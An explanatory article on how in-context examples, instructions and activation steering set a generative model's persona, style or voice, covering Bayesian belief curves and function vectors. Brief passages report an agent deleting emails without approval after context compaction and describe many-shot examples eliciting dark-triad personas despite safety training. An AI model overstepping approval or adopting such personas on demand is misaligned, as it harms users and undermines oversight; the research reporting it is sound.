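# How In-Context Examples Set Style and Identity in Generative Models

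## What an exemplar is and what it can pass on

A generative model is a program that produces text, speech or images after training on large collections of them. It can take on a character, writing style, voice or visual look from examples in its input, without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. An example whose traits appear in the output this way is called an exemplar.

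Suppose a user gives a chatbot a dozen questions, each answered in the voice of a grumpy lighthouse keeper, and then asks a new one. The reply will probably be grumpy too. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested a similar effect in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open chat model, up to 128 exchanges. Each exchange asked whether a statement was "something you would say" and included the yes or no that a particular character, such as a narcissist, would give. After enough exchanges, the model answered new questions as the narcissist would. A text exemplar of this kind, which pairs an input with an answer to imitate, is called a demonstration. The character that a language model speaks as is called its persona.

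A speech model can work from much less. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes one that needs a three-second recording, called the voice prompt, to read new text aloud in the same voice. For an image model, the exemplar may be a painting. In *StyleID++*, Xie and Kitahara (2026) had image models, with no further training, redraw each of 20 photographs in the style of each of 103 paintings, making 2,060 pictures in all.

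### From input to output

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Speech models also cut sound into tokens. Qwen3-TTS has one tokenizer that produces 25 tokens a second and another that produces 12.5, so each step of the slower one covers 80 milliseconds. The context is everything available to the model when it generates the next piece of output, including the user's input and what the model has already produced.

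Inside the network, each token becomes a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer recomputes. Activations change with the input, while the network's weights stay the same. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, information passes from one token to another through attention. This is why Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the effect of examples in the attention heads, the units that carry out attention.

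Attention is a weighted reading of earlier material. From each token's activations a head computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. It compares the query of the newest token with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the values in those proportions. Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, give the standard formula:

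$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values, $d$ is the dimension of each key, and softmax turns scores into weights. If three tokens score 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights are about 67, 24 and 9 percent. A token from the lighthouse keeper's answers that matches the query well can therefore dominate a head's output, even if it is thousands of tokens back.

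A language model generates text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the context, and the computation runs again. Many image models instead start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step; Xie and Kitahara used 20 steps with one model and 14 with another. In their method, at certain layers and steps, the new picture supplies the queries and the example painting supplies the keys and values, so each patch of the new picture takes its appearance from patches of the painting. Some speech models combine the two methods. Alania-2, a Turkish system for telephone assistants and narration (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, *Alania-2*, 2026), generates sound in 0.16-second slices and produces each slice in ten steps of noise removal.

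### Four ways to give a model a trait

Someone who wants a chatbot to talk like a pirate can show it pirate answers or write "you are a pirate". They can also steer it, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on pirate conversations. Only fine-tuning changes the weights. Examples and instructions change only the context, and the effect of steering ends when the direction is no longer added.

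A model will name the capital of Egypt whether its prompt lists other countries with their capitals or just asks for the capital. But Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, found that examples and instructions mostly engage different attention heads. Of the 20 heads that mattered most for each kind of prompt, the two shared seven in the 3-billion-parameter Llama models and four in the 8-billion-parameter ones. Learning from examples also works well in models without chat training, while following instructions depends much more on it. The researchers tested short tasks like naming capitals, so the result applies to personas only by analogy, but it gives some reason to expect that a described character and a demonstrated one will not behave identically.

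Steering requires a direction, which is usually found by averaging the model's activations on prompts that bring out a trait and subtracting the average on prompts that bring out its opposite. During generation an activation $v$ then becomes $v + m \cdot d$, where $d$ is now that direction and $m$ sets the strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with plain instructions over 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with another model scoring the answers out of 100. Steering did slightly better on personality traits such as extraversion (90.8 against 87.9) but much worse on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). A direction can apparently strengthen a disposition but not supply the facts of a person's life. Steering also made the answers less coherent, with a coherence score of 49.3 across all trials, compared with about 88 for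 instructions.

Alania-2 offers three of these routes for a voice. A customer can upload a recording of 3 to 30 seconds, describe the voice in words, or have the company train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on one to five minutes of one person's speech. A description works well for inventing a voice (30 of 32 attempts had the requested gender) but hardly for matching a particular person. The adapter gives the closest match. For four speakers, similarity to a recording the system had not used rose from about 0.65 with the short recording to 0.77 with the adapter, where 1 is a perfect match. Training took about two minutes, so for voices there is now little practical difference between giving the model an example and training it.

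A dozen answers can have this much effect while the weights stay fixed, perhaps because the model has already learned the character they show. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters during their initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that a chat model plays by default. On this view, demonstrations are evidence about which of these characters is speaking, and need not teach the model a new one. Bigelow and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for how the evidence adds up.

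### Style, identity and values

Style is how something looks or sounds, such as the slang and sentence length in a text, the brushwork in a painting, or the prosody of speech (its rhythm, stress, pauses and intonation). Identity is who is speaking or depicted. A persona's identity is its name and life story. A voice's identity is mainly its timbre, the sound quality by which listeners recognise a speaker, and in a picture identity may be a particular face. Values are what a character would endorse or do when something is at stake, and they matter mostly for language models.

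An exemplar can pass on only what it contains, and it rarely contains tone, personal facts and values in equal amounts. For example, a keeper's twelve answers about fog and ferries might be grumpy in every line but mention his name only once. If they give no hint of what he would do with a wallet he found on the pier, the model falls back on its own defaults when asked about it.

This can't be the whole explanation, because values transfer poorly even when someone spells them out. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) instructed a large Llama model to be one of 15 historical characters, with a rich description of each. The model answered in character every time it was asked for basic facts such as its name and birthplace. It scored 59 out of 100 for staying in character when asked what it would do as ruler of the world or what it thought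 about truth. Fine-tuning on 300 answers raised that score to 86.8 and left its performance on the identity questions about the same.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ANIMASK*, studied choices instead of opinions. They paused 40 stories midway and had six language models play the characters from there. At 3,846 decisions, they compared the character's choice with the one the same model made without the persona, when it was given only the name, the place and the factual memories. In interviews during the story, the characters stayed intact throughout, with average scores between 87 and 96 out of 100, but the persona demonstrably changed fewer than one in five choices.

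That figure should be read with care because on three choices in four the model's default already fell within what the persona would accept, so there was often nothing to change. The comparison also sorts actions into only five grades, from yielding to crossing a line, so it misses differences within a grade. The informative cases are the one in six where the persona would have pressed on but the model's default was to hold back. The paper's interpretation is that the persona determines who the character is, and the underlying model determines how far that character will go.

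Two other results point the same way. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that persona descriptions made models describe themselves more consistently but did not make those self-descriptions better predictors of what the models did in a separate session. *Many Are My Names* (2026) examined a Gemma model's activations under four role-play personas. Tone and subject matter differed between personas, but much of the default assistant's activation pattern remained. This pattern was absent for characters in a story the model was writing, which suggests that the network processes playing a character differently from writing about one.

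In speech, the split depends partly on how the system represents the recording. Qwen3-TTS can reduce it to a speaker embedding, a single vector that summarises the voice, or keep the recording and its transcript in the context, which preserves prosody better. The traits are also hard to measure separately. Saygili and colleagues found that a style instruction alone lowered the similarity score of an unchanged speaker from about 0.91 to between 0.64 and 0.80. Either changing the style makes the voice less recognisable, or the score confuses style with identity.

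### Why a trait lasts, and what happens when the exemplar goes

The lighthouse keeper can be as grumpy in the fortieth sentence as in the first, even though the model's weights haven't changed, because the exemplar is still in the context. A language model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in the KV cache and attends to them again for each new token. A speaker embedding does the same job in condensed form, since every step of generation can use it. A new conversation without the demonstrations starts from the default assistant.

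The model's own output also reinforces a trait, because each grumpy reply joins the context and acts as another demonstration. This makes the trait more durable, but the model is then partly copying its own copies, and small errors can build up. Alania-2 splits long texts into chunks of at most 140 characters, and its developers tried conditioning each chunk on the end of the previous one. Pronunciation errors fell, but the voice drifted from chunk to chunk, and similarity to the speaker dropped by 0.058 to 0.074. The loss is modest, since the developers warn against reading much into differences below about 0.05, but it was enough for them to go back to conditioning every chunk on the original recording.

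In principle, once an exemplar leaves the context, it can influence the model only through what later text has picked up from it. An exemplar can leave when a system deletes part of the KV cache to save memory. Chen and colleagues found that these deletions can affect one instruction much more than others in the same prompt. Models kept following most of a prompt but ignored the line that told them to keep it secret. An exemplar can also leave when a system replaces a long history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on standing requests such as "don't act until I tell you to", and on average the summaries kept only 17 percent of them. In one experiment, an agent tidying an inbox deleted emails without approval in none of 100 sessions before the summary and in 30 after it. Requests that the model had earlier repeated in its own words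 were more likely to be kept.

Those tests used instructions, and demonstrations may well fare worse. A summary might note that the user likes a gruff tone, but it is unlikely to reproduce twelve gruff answers, so the model is left with a description of the character instead of examples of it. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a study of coding agents, points out that a summary restates the agent's situation "in another voice", and that this can shift how cautious the agent is. Fine-tuning avoids the problem because the trait no longer depends on the context, but this also makes the trait harder to remove.

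### Persistence, separability, overridability

Persistence is how long an induced trait lasts. For example, when a model narrates an audiobook from a twenty-second recording of a grandmother, the voice may still sound like her in chapter twelve, or it may have become smoother and less distinctive.

Separability is whether a model can copy one trait of an exemplar without the others. Suppose a couple want their wedding photograph in the style of a watercolour of a harbour, with its soft washes of colour but no masts behind the bride. If masts do appear, that is content leakage, which *CLeaR* (2026) defines as objects, layout or meaning from the style image turning up in the result. *CLeaR* also describes why leakage is hard to prevent, which is that strongly suppressing the harbour tends to weaken the watercolour style.

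Overridability is how easily a later input or intervention removes the trait. For example, a shop might give its support chatbot a page of cheerful sample replies, and a customer closing the account of a parent who has died might ask it to stop joking. The shop wants the chatbot to drop the cheerful tone immediately, but it doesn't want another customer to be able to make the chatbot rude by pasting in a page of insults, even though the model receives both messages as more context.

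## How examples add up as evidence for a character

A chatbot given three answers in the voice of a grumpy lighthouse keeper may stay polite, but given thirty, it may use that voice every time. Bigelow and colleagues (November 2025, revised March 2026) treat this change as a shift in the odds that the target character is speaking ($c$) rather than someone else ($c'$). Each example that fits the character raises these odds, and steering changes the starting odds. The researchers call the resulting probability of $c$ the model's "belief" in the character. They measure it from the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no", so the term doesn't imply inner conviction.

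### From Bayes' rule to a formula

Odds compare the probability of something with the probability of its opposite, so 80 percent is odds of 4 to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing examples $x$ are the odds beforehand multiplied by a likelihood ratio:

$$\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=\frac{p(c)}{p(c')}\times\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x\mid c')}$$

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the examples if $c$ is speaking divided by their probability if $c'$ is. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so examples and steering can be separate terms in a sum. Log odds of 0 mean that $c$ has a 50 percent chance of being the speaker, and negative log odds mean that $c$ is less likely than $c'$.

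The starting point, $b$, is the log odds of a character before any examples or steering. In a chat model, $b$ is negative for a psychopath or a nihilist because chat training suppresses such characters. Bigelow and colleagues can't observe $b$ directly, so they estimate it from the model's behaviour.

For the examples, suppose that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log probability whenever an answer conflicts with it. All the answers in the main experiments fit the character, so $c$ loses nothing and $c'$ loses the same amount each time. The evidence would then grow in a straight line with the number of examples, $N$. In real language models it grows more slowly. Earlier work had found that the contribution of the $n$th example shrinks roughly as $A/n^{\alpha}$, where $A$ is a constant and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Adding up the contributions gives approximately

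$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn=\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha}=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is how quickly further examples lose value. This discount comes from observed behaviour rather than from Bayes' rule, which would give $\alpha=0$ for independent examples.

The steering term depends on an assumption about activations, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that an activation $v$ is a weighted sum of nearly perpendicular directions, each standing for one concept, and that the log odds of a concept rise in proportion to the amount of its direction in $v$. Adding $m$ units of the character's direction $d$ then raises the log odds by $a\cdot m$, where $a$ is a constant. This shift is the same whatever the prompt contains, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as a change to the prior odds. The three terms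 together are

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{p(c'\mid x)}=a\cdot m+b+\gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

The logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the log odds $z$ back into a probability. (The paper switches between two sign conventions for this function, so some of its printed equations differ from these by a minus sign.) The character becomes the more likely speaker when the log odds pass zero. Setting the sum to zero and solving for $N$ gives the crossover point:

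$$N^{*}=\left[\frac{-(a\cdot m+b)}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

If $a\cdot m+b$ is already positive, the character leads before the first example and there is no crossover to find.

### A worked example

For a character with $b=-4$, $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $a=1$, the log odds are $\sqrt{N}-4+m$. These values are invented to make the arithmetic easy. The probability of an in-character answer is then as follows.

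| Examples | Steering −1 | No steering | Steering +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 36 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Without steering, the crossover comes at 16 examples. Steering of +1 moves it to 9, and steering of −1 moves it to 25. Changing the steering from −1 to +1 has the most effect near the crossover, adding 46 percentage points with 16 examples but only about four with 0 or 64 examples.

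This is also why a character can seem to appear suddenly. Someone who tries four examples and sees little effect might conclude that examples won't bring out the character, when 36 would do so nearly nine times in ten. The apparent suddenness also depends partly on the graph. Researchers often plot these curves on an axis where each step doubles the number of examples, which compresses the later part of the rise. The probability in the table rises fairly gradually with each added example.

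A less favourable prior delays the crossover but doesn't prevent it. Changing $b$ from −4 to −8 raises $N^{*}$ from 16 to 64, because with $\alpha=0.5$ the number of examples needed grows as the square of $b$. This fits the finding that many examples can weaken safety training. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared the plain and chat-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They estimated that chat training lowered the prior for unwanted traits, but enough examples still brought the traits out.

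### How well the formula fits

Bigelow and colleagues tested five characters. Three had the "dark triad" traits of psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism, one was a moral nihilist, and one believed that life has no meaning. Each character had 1,000 statements, half of which it would accept and half reject, so a model that answered "yes" to everything would match the character only half the time.

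They tried 25 different numbers of examples, from 0 to 128, each with 100 random sequences, and repeated this across a range of steering strengths. For each model and character, they averaged the results over the 100 sequences and fitted the four numbers $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to 725 of these averages. They then held out two or three neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths from the rest. For Llama-3.1-8B, the predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the real ones at 0.97. For Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, two open models of similar size, the overall correlations were 0.98 and 0.97, and the crossover correlations were 0.91 and 0.97.

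The formula fitted Llama-3.1-70B just as well, with a correlation of 0.98, but this larger model took on the characters after only a few examples. The correlation was lower (0.87) for traits that chat models already tend to show, such as an interest in science. Another test involved no character, and the model had to learn swapped sentiment labels for sentences from financial news. This took many more examples than the characters did, but the correlation was still 0.96. The formula may therefore describe how a model learns almost any rule for labelling statements, with characters as one case.

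Steering was the less reliable half of the account. In Llama-3.1-8B it behaved as predicted only at moderate strengths, up to 3 in either direction for the dark triad and 1.5 for the two nihilists. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards 50/50, even after many examples. Steering usually worked in only one or a few layers, and on some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, it had no clear effect. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including that their method of finding the direction failed or that these models don't represent the characters as linear directions.

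### Choosing examples that count for more

The formula gives all examples the same strength, although some reveal more than others. "Books are an important part of my life" suits a lover of literature, but many other people would agree with it. The likelihood ratio captures this difference, because a statement is strong evidence for a character only if other speakers are less likely to make it.

Choi and Li (2024), in *PICLe*, had already used this ratio to select examples. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on a pool of statements about the target character, which took less than a minute. They then scored each statement $x$ by how much more probable it was for the fine-tuned copy than for the original:

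$$\delta(x)=\log p_{\text{persona}}(x)-\log p_{\text{original}}(x)$$

The method put the highest-scoring statements, with their yes or no answers, into the original model's prompt, and used the fine-tuned copy only to choose them. For the literature lover, it picked long, specific statements about what fiction does for the imagination or how a writer's life affects the work. Choosing the statements to which the original model assigned the highest probability gave bland ones like the sentence about books.

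Choi and Li tested 99 characters on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama-2. With three examples chosen by the ratio, the model gave the character's answer 88.1 percent of the time, compared with 65.5 percent with no examples. That comparison overstates the benefit of choosing by the ratio, because any examples help. The table compares the method with choosing examples at random and with choosing the statements most similar to the question.

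| How the examples were chosen | Three from the full pool | Three the character agrees with | Ten from the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 79.7% | 91.5% | 87.9% |
| By similarity to the question | 84.6% | 92.4% | 88.9% |
| By likelihood ratio | 88.1% | 93.1% | 92.3% |

The full pool included statements that the character would reject, paired with the answer "no". When the researchers used only statements that the character would accept, the advantage of choosing by ratio over choosing at random shrank from 8.4 points to 1.6. Three random statements that the character would accept even did better than three chosen by ratio from the full pool. For short yes-or-no statements, then, showing what the character believes seems to matter more than using the most distinctive examples available. Simply naming the trait and telling the model to adopt it gave 53.9 percent, worse than giving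 no instruction, and a one-sentence description gave 74.9 percent.

### Whether the model is doing Bayesian inference

A correlation of 0.98 does not settle whether the Bayesian interpretation is right. Without the Bayesian terms, the formula is a logistic curve with two inputs, and its "prior" is the curve's starting height. With four adjustable parameters, it can fit many smooth S-shaped curves. The held-out data were also close to the fitting data, with the same characters and numbers of examples but different steering strengths. The more impressive result is that the effects of steering and examples add together. The same $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ worked at every moderate steering strength, which could easily have turned out otherwise.

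Arora and colleagues compared a Bayesian curve with rivals on seven chat models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. Their tests included three personality datasets from the collection that Bigelow and colleagues later used. The average error was 0.163 for the Bayesian curve and between 0.160 and 0.168 for three curves with no Bayesian basis, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. In small models that they trained on artificial data, the researchers fitted each curve to the first 5 percent of the examples, and the Bayesian curve predicted the rest best, with an error of 0.049 against 0.062 for the runner-up. They conclude that Bayesian inference is compatible with the models' behavior, but say explicitly that they have not proved it.

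Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula fits averages better than it fits individual runs. An average of 50 percent could mean that the model is undecided in every conversation, or that it is fully in character in half of them and not at all in the others. A smooth average curve could also hide abrupt changes that come at a different point in each conversation. The average alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a particular prompt will bring out a character.

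Another test doesn't depend on fitting a curve. A consistent Bayesian reasoner learns nothing new from its own guesses, so if it makes a guess, adds it to the evidence and guesses again, its forecast should stay the same on average. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fabian Falck and others found in 2024 that language models violated this property on artificial tasks, and concluded that the models are not Bayesian in general. Kim and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row. Its average forecast drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently drawn answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. A settled average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove that it holds.

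This matters for characters because a model's own replies also serve as demonstrations. If the model's inferences were consistently Bayesian, its replies would not strengthen the character on average, although a single conversation could still settle firmly into or out of character. The early drift is a reason to doubt that models infer this way at the start of a conversation, but none of these studies ran the test on characters.

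A rival explanation is that models copy patterns from the prompt without inferring a hidden concept. Many language models contain induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In March 2026 Arditi argued that induction heads fully explain how Llama-3.1-8B learns a task in which it reads random walks through an invented network of words and has to name a word connected to the latest one. In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks through two networks, a grid and a ring, and fitted a version of the belief formula to each. They conclude that copying and inference about the network's overall shape work side by side.

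The paper's best evidence is a steering experiment. Adding a single "grid minus ring" direction recovered 45 percent of the difference between the model's predictions for the two networks, while random directions of the same length did almost nothing. The paper also attributes the model's need for more context on the grid to a bias against complicated structures. This argument is weaker because the experiment compared only two networks, and the ring has fewer connections to memorise, so a model that only copied from its context might also learn the ring sooner.

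Plain copying can't explain the results on characters, because the model judged new statements and the correct answers were evenly split between yes and no. But a simple rule such as "agree with anything callous" could explain them. The yes-or-no tests show that a model can sort statements as a psychopath would, but not that it would act like one.

### Order, wording and steering

The formula depends on the number of examples, not their order. In its general form, if $k$ of the $N$ examples contradict the character, the evidence becomes $\gamma N^{-\alpha}(N-2k)$. Sixteen answers in character and sixteen out of character would cancel, whichever group came first. The character experiments did not test such mixtures, but *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar with coin tosses. Three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters saw a list of 100 tosses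 whose share of heads changed halfway, and their predictions followed the last fifty tosses much more closely than the first fifty. If characters work the same way, recent examples count for more than earlier ones, and the formula leaves out this difference.

Li and colleagues also distinguish a model's current prediction from how easily new evidence changes it. One head in two tosses and twenty heads in forty both suggest a fair coin, but one more head should change the first estimate much more than the second. The researchers showed nine models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, either 64 written-out tosses or a summary giving the totals. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how far the models' estimates moved. An ideal observer would treat both versions as worth 64 tosses. The models' estimates moved as if the written-out tosses were worth between 20 and 53, and the summary between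 9 and 151. Larger models were no closer to 64. Three models that reasoned in writing first, and so put the totals into the context themselves, came much closer, at 58 to 67.

Two prompts can therefore produce the same answer now but different answers after a few contrary messages. Someone who replaces a page of sample replies with a summary could find that the chatbot sounds right in a quick test but drops the character sooner, or keeps it longer, than before. This is an extrapolation from coins, but it gives a reason to test a character with contrary messages as well as friendly questions.

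Whether steering acts like a prior depends on how long it is applied. Bigelow and colleagues applied it throughout, and Li and colleagues agree that this adds a constant to the log odds, which new evidence does not remove. Li and colleagues then added the steering direction only at the last few positions of a list of tosses. After 16 new tosses, at most 12 percent of the steering effect survived in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 24 percent in Qwen3-8B, compared with 42 and 43 percent of the effect of real tosses. A neutral passage of the same length did not remove the steering effect, so the loss came from the new evidence and not from the added length. But Qwen3.8-27B, a newer model in which most layers use a running memory instead of attention, kept 40 percent of the effect when the direction was added at sixteen positions.

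The assumption that each concept has its own straight, independent direction is also doubtful. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave a small Llama model lists of random numbers and found that its estimates of their average lay along a curve in the space of activations. Steering in a straight line from an average of 300 towards 700 produced predictions centred on 500 but spread much too widely. Steering along the curve kept the spread closer to the right size. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed its belief in anger. A formula that compares one character with all the others can't represent such side effects. Steering a chatbot to be grumpier might also make it more cynical, and a test for grumpiness alone would miss that.

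Li and colleagues also tested where the model gets the evidence when it makes a prediction. They let Llama-3.1-8B process 64 tosses and then hid the first 48 from all later positions. Only about a third of the list's influence on the next prediction remained, even though the model had processed the last 16 tosses with the earlier ones in view. They take this to mean that the model rereads the evidence from the context each time it answers rather than keeping a running total.

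## How attention heads carry the examples

If a model rereads its examples each time it answers, it must do so through its attention heads. Todd and colleagues found that ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, an older open model with 6 billion parameters, carried much of the effect of the examples across many different tasks. For a given task, the sum of these heads' outputs is called a function vector. Adding it to the model's activations can make the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples.

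### Extracting a function vector

The tasks are short mappings, such as a word to its opposite or a country to its capital. For opposites, the procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers collect prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean →". They record each head's output at the last token, where the model is about to answer, and average it over the prompts.
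2. They shuffle the answers so that the examples no longer show a pattern ("hot → small, big → cold, clean →"). The model now finds "dirty" less likely.
3. They run the shuffled prompt again, but replace one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of "dirty".
4. They repeat this for every head, average the scores over many prompts and tasks, and keep the highest-scoring heads.
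5. They add up the average outputs of those heads on the opposites prompts, which gives the function vector for opposites.
6. They give the model a prompt with no examples, only "clean →", and add the vector to its activations at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers.

In symbols, $\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on good prompts for task $t$, $\tilde{p}$ is a shuffled prompt, $y$ is the right answer and $A$ is the set of chosen heads:

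$$\text{score}(j)=P\left(y\mid\tilde{p},\ a_j:=\bar{a}_j^{\,t}\right)-P\left(y\mid\tilde{p}\right),\qquad v_t=\sum_{j\in A}\bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

If the model gives "dirty" a probability of 10 percent on the shuffled prompt and 18 percent with one head replaced, that head scores 0.08 on that prompt. Most heads score close to zero.

Across six tasks, GPT-J answered 5.5 percent of questions correctly with no examples and 57.5 percent with the vector added. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent. The test included only questions each model could answer with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of the examples' effect the vector reproduces. Choosing the heads was essential, since accuracy reached only 9.5 percent when the researchers averaged GPT-J's whole activation at one layer and added that instead.

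Adding the vector in the late layers has little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation that later layers must carry out, rather than containing the answer itself. The heads also attend much more to the answers in the examples than to the questions. If personas work in a similar way, the lighthouse keeper's replies would matter more than what people asked him. The heads would pass on something like "answer as this man does", and later layers would compute how he would talk about the weather.

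### How the examples combine

Averaging over many prompts hides what any single example contributes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, therefore computed a separate vector for each prompt. They also computed one for each example, by blocking attention so that the last token could see only that example and the question. They then tested whether the prompt's vector $v$ was a weighted sum of the example vectors $v_i$:

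$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i$$

They fitted one weight $w_i$ for each position in the list across a whole batch of prompts, so the fit could not adapt to individual prompts. The sum came close to the real vector. Their average cosine similarity was at least 0.925, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. The average $R^2$, the share of the variation that the sum accounts for, was at least 0.875.

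An invented case with three examples of the past tense shows how the sum works. "Buy → bought" is clear, but "put → put" and "let → let" could also mean "repeat the word". Real function vectors have thousands of numbers, but the vectors here have only two, which measure the strength of the "past tense" signal and the "repeat" signal, in that order.

| Example | Its vector | Equal weights | Clear example favoured |
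|---|---|---|---|
| buy → bought | (4, 0) | 1/3 | 0.6 |
| put → put | (2, 2) | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| let → let | (2, 2) | 1/3 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | | (2.67, 1.33) | (3.2, 0.8) |

With equal weights, the signal for the past tense is twice as strong as the signal for repeating. With the same examples but more weight on the clear one, it is four times as strong.

The two sums in the table also have a cosine similarity of 0.98. A cosine of 0.925 is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, because examples of one task tend to produce similar vectors anyway. For a better test, Wang and colleagues used the reconstructed vector in place of the real one on prompts without examples. According to their conference slides, it recovered at least 97 percent of the real vector's accuracy. Most of these tests used three or five examples, with a small check at twenty, so they provide little evidence about prompts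 with a hundred.

The model shifts attention towards clear examples. In one test, Wang and colleagues gave gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, ten past-tense examples, only three of which were clear, and compared the normal model with a version in which the examples could not attend to one another. In the restricted version, the function-vector heads gave the three clear examples 32 percent of their attention, and each clear example got only slightly more than its neighbours. In the normal model, the three clear examples got 61 percent, and the first of them, third in the list, got 27 percent, up from 9 percent in the restricted version.

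Comparing the examples with each other evidently helps the model identify the informative ones. Most of the benefit came from changes in the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend. Changes in the values, which determine what information the heads take from those positions, helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

On one ambiguous task, the question had less influence than the examples. The vector gave 52 percent accuracy, which fell to 39 percent when the researchers took the last token's query from a prompt with a different question, and to 19 percent when they took it from a prompt with unrelated examples. The amount of text changed can't fully explain this difference. Replacing ten examples changes far more text than replacing one question, yet the question mattered more on tasks about capital letters.

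This means the model itself accounts for part of the advantage of distinctive examples, which Choi and Li found using a selection step outside the model. If characters work like verb tenses, one reply in which the keeper shouts at a ferry passenger could count for more than several dull remarks about fog, even if no one removes the dull ones. Wang and colleagues also suggest that once a few examples have set the direction, further ones are largely redundant, which may partly explain why each new example adds less in Bigelow and colleagues' formula.

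When all the examples are clear, position matters more than content. In the restricted version, the heads attend more to the latest examples, and in the normal model this bias weakens as the list gets longer. With ten examples, attention was nearly even across the list. This suggests that order may matter less in a long page of sample replies, but the tests didn't include examples that contradicted each other, which is where order is most likely to matter.

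### Examples and instructions take different routes

Davidson and colleagues extended the method to instructions. An instruction has no answers to shuffle, so for the comparison prompts they replaced it with unrelated text, such as a passage from Wikipedia, an instruction for another task or a string of random but equally probable tokens. In the best models, the extracted vectors raised accuracy from below 20 percent to above 50 percent on prompts with neither examples nor instructions.

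The overlap of four to seven heads among the top 20 is small but well above chance, since two random sets of 20 from the 1,024 heads of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would share fewer than one on average. Examples and instructions therefore seem to act through mostly different heads, with some in common. The exact overlap probably depends on the method of choosing heads. Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026), in *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, found that a different selection method gave more accurate instruction vectors.

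Adding both vectors usually gave better results than adding either alone. The exception was the version of Llama-3.1-8B without chat training, where the researchers had probably added the vectors at an unsuitable layer. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, and for some models and tests this worked about as well as adding both. Part of the gain therefore comes from the stronger intervention, rather than from examples and instructions contributing different information. The researchers did not determine how large that part is.

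They also took the heads that mattered for one kind of prompt and recorded their outputs on the other kind. The heads found with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from examples, but the heads found with examples were less useful for building one from instructions. The effect of instructions was also spread more thinly over the network. The researchers take these results as a sign that learning from examples is the more basic ability and that chat training adds another mechanism for instructions.

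This gives some support to the common practice of giving a chatbot both a character description and sample replies. But if a developer finds that the effect of "you are a grumpy lighthouse keeper" fades after an hour, that does not show how long the effect of twelve grumpy sample replies would last.

### The format gets into the vector

Function vectors would be especially useful if they represented a task in the abstract, so that the vector for "opposite" was the same in any language or layout. Todd and colleagues found some evidence for this. Their vectors still worked with different labels and separators around the examples, and the vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences.

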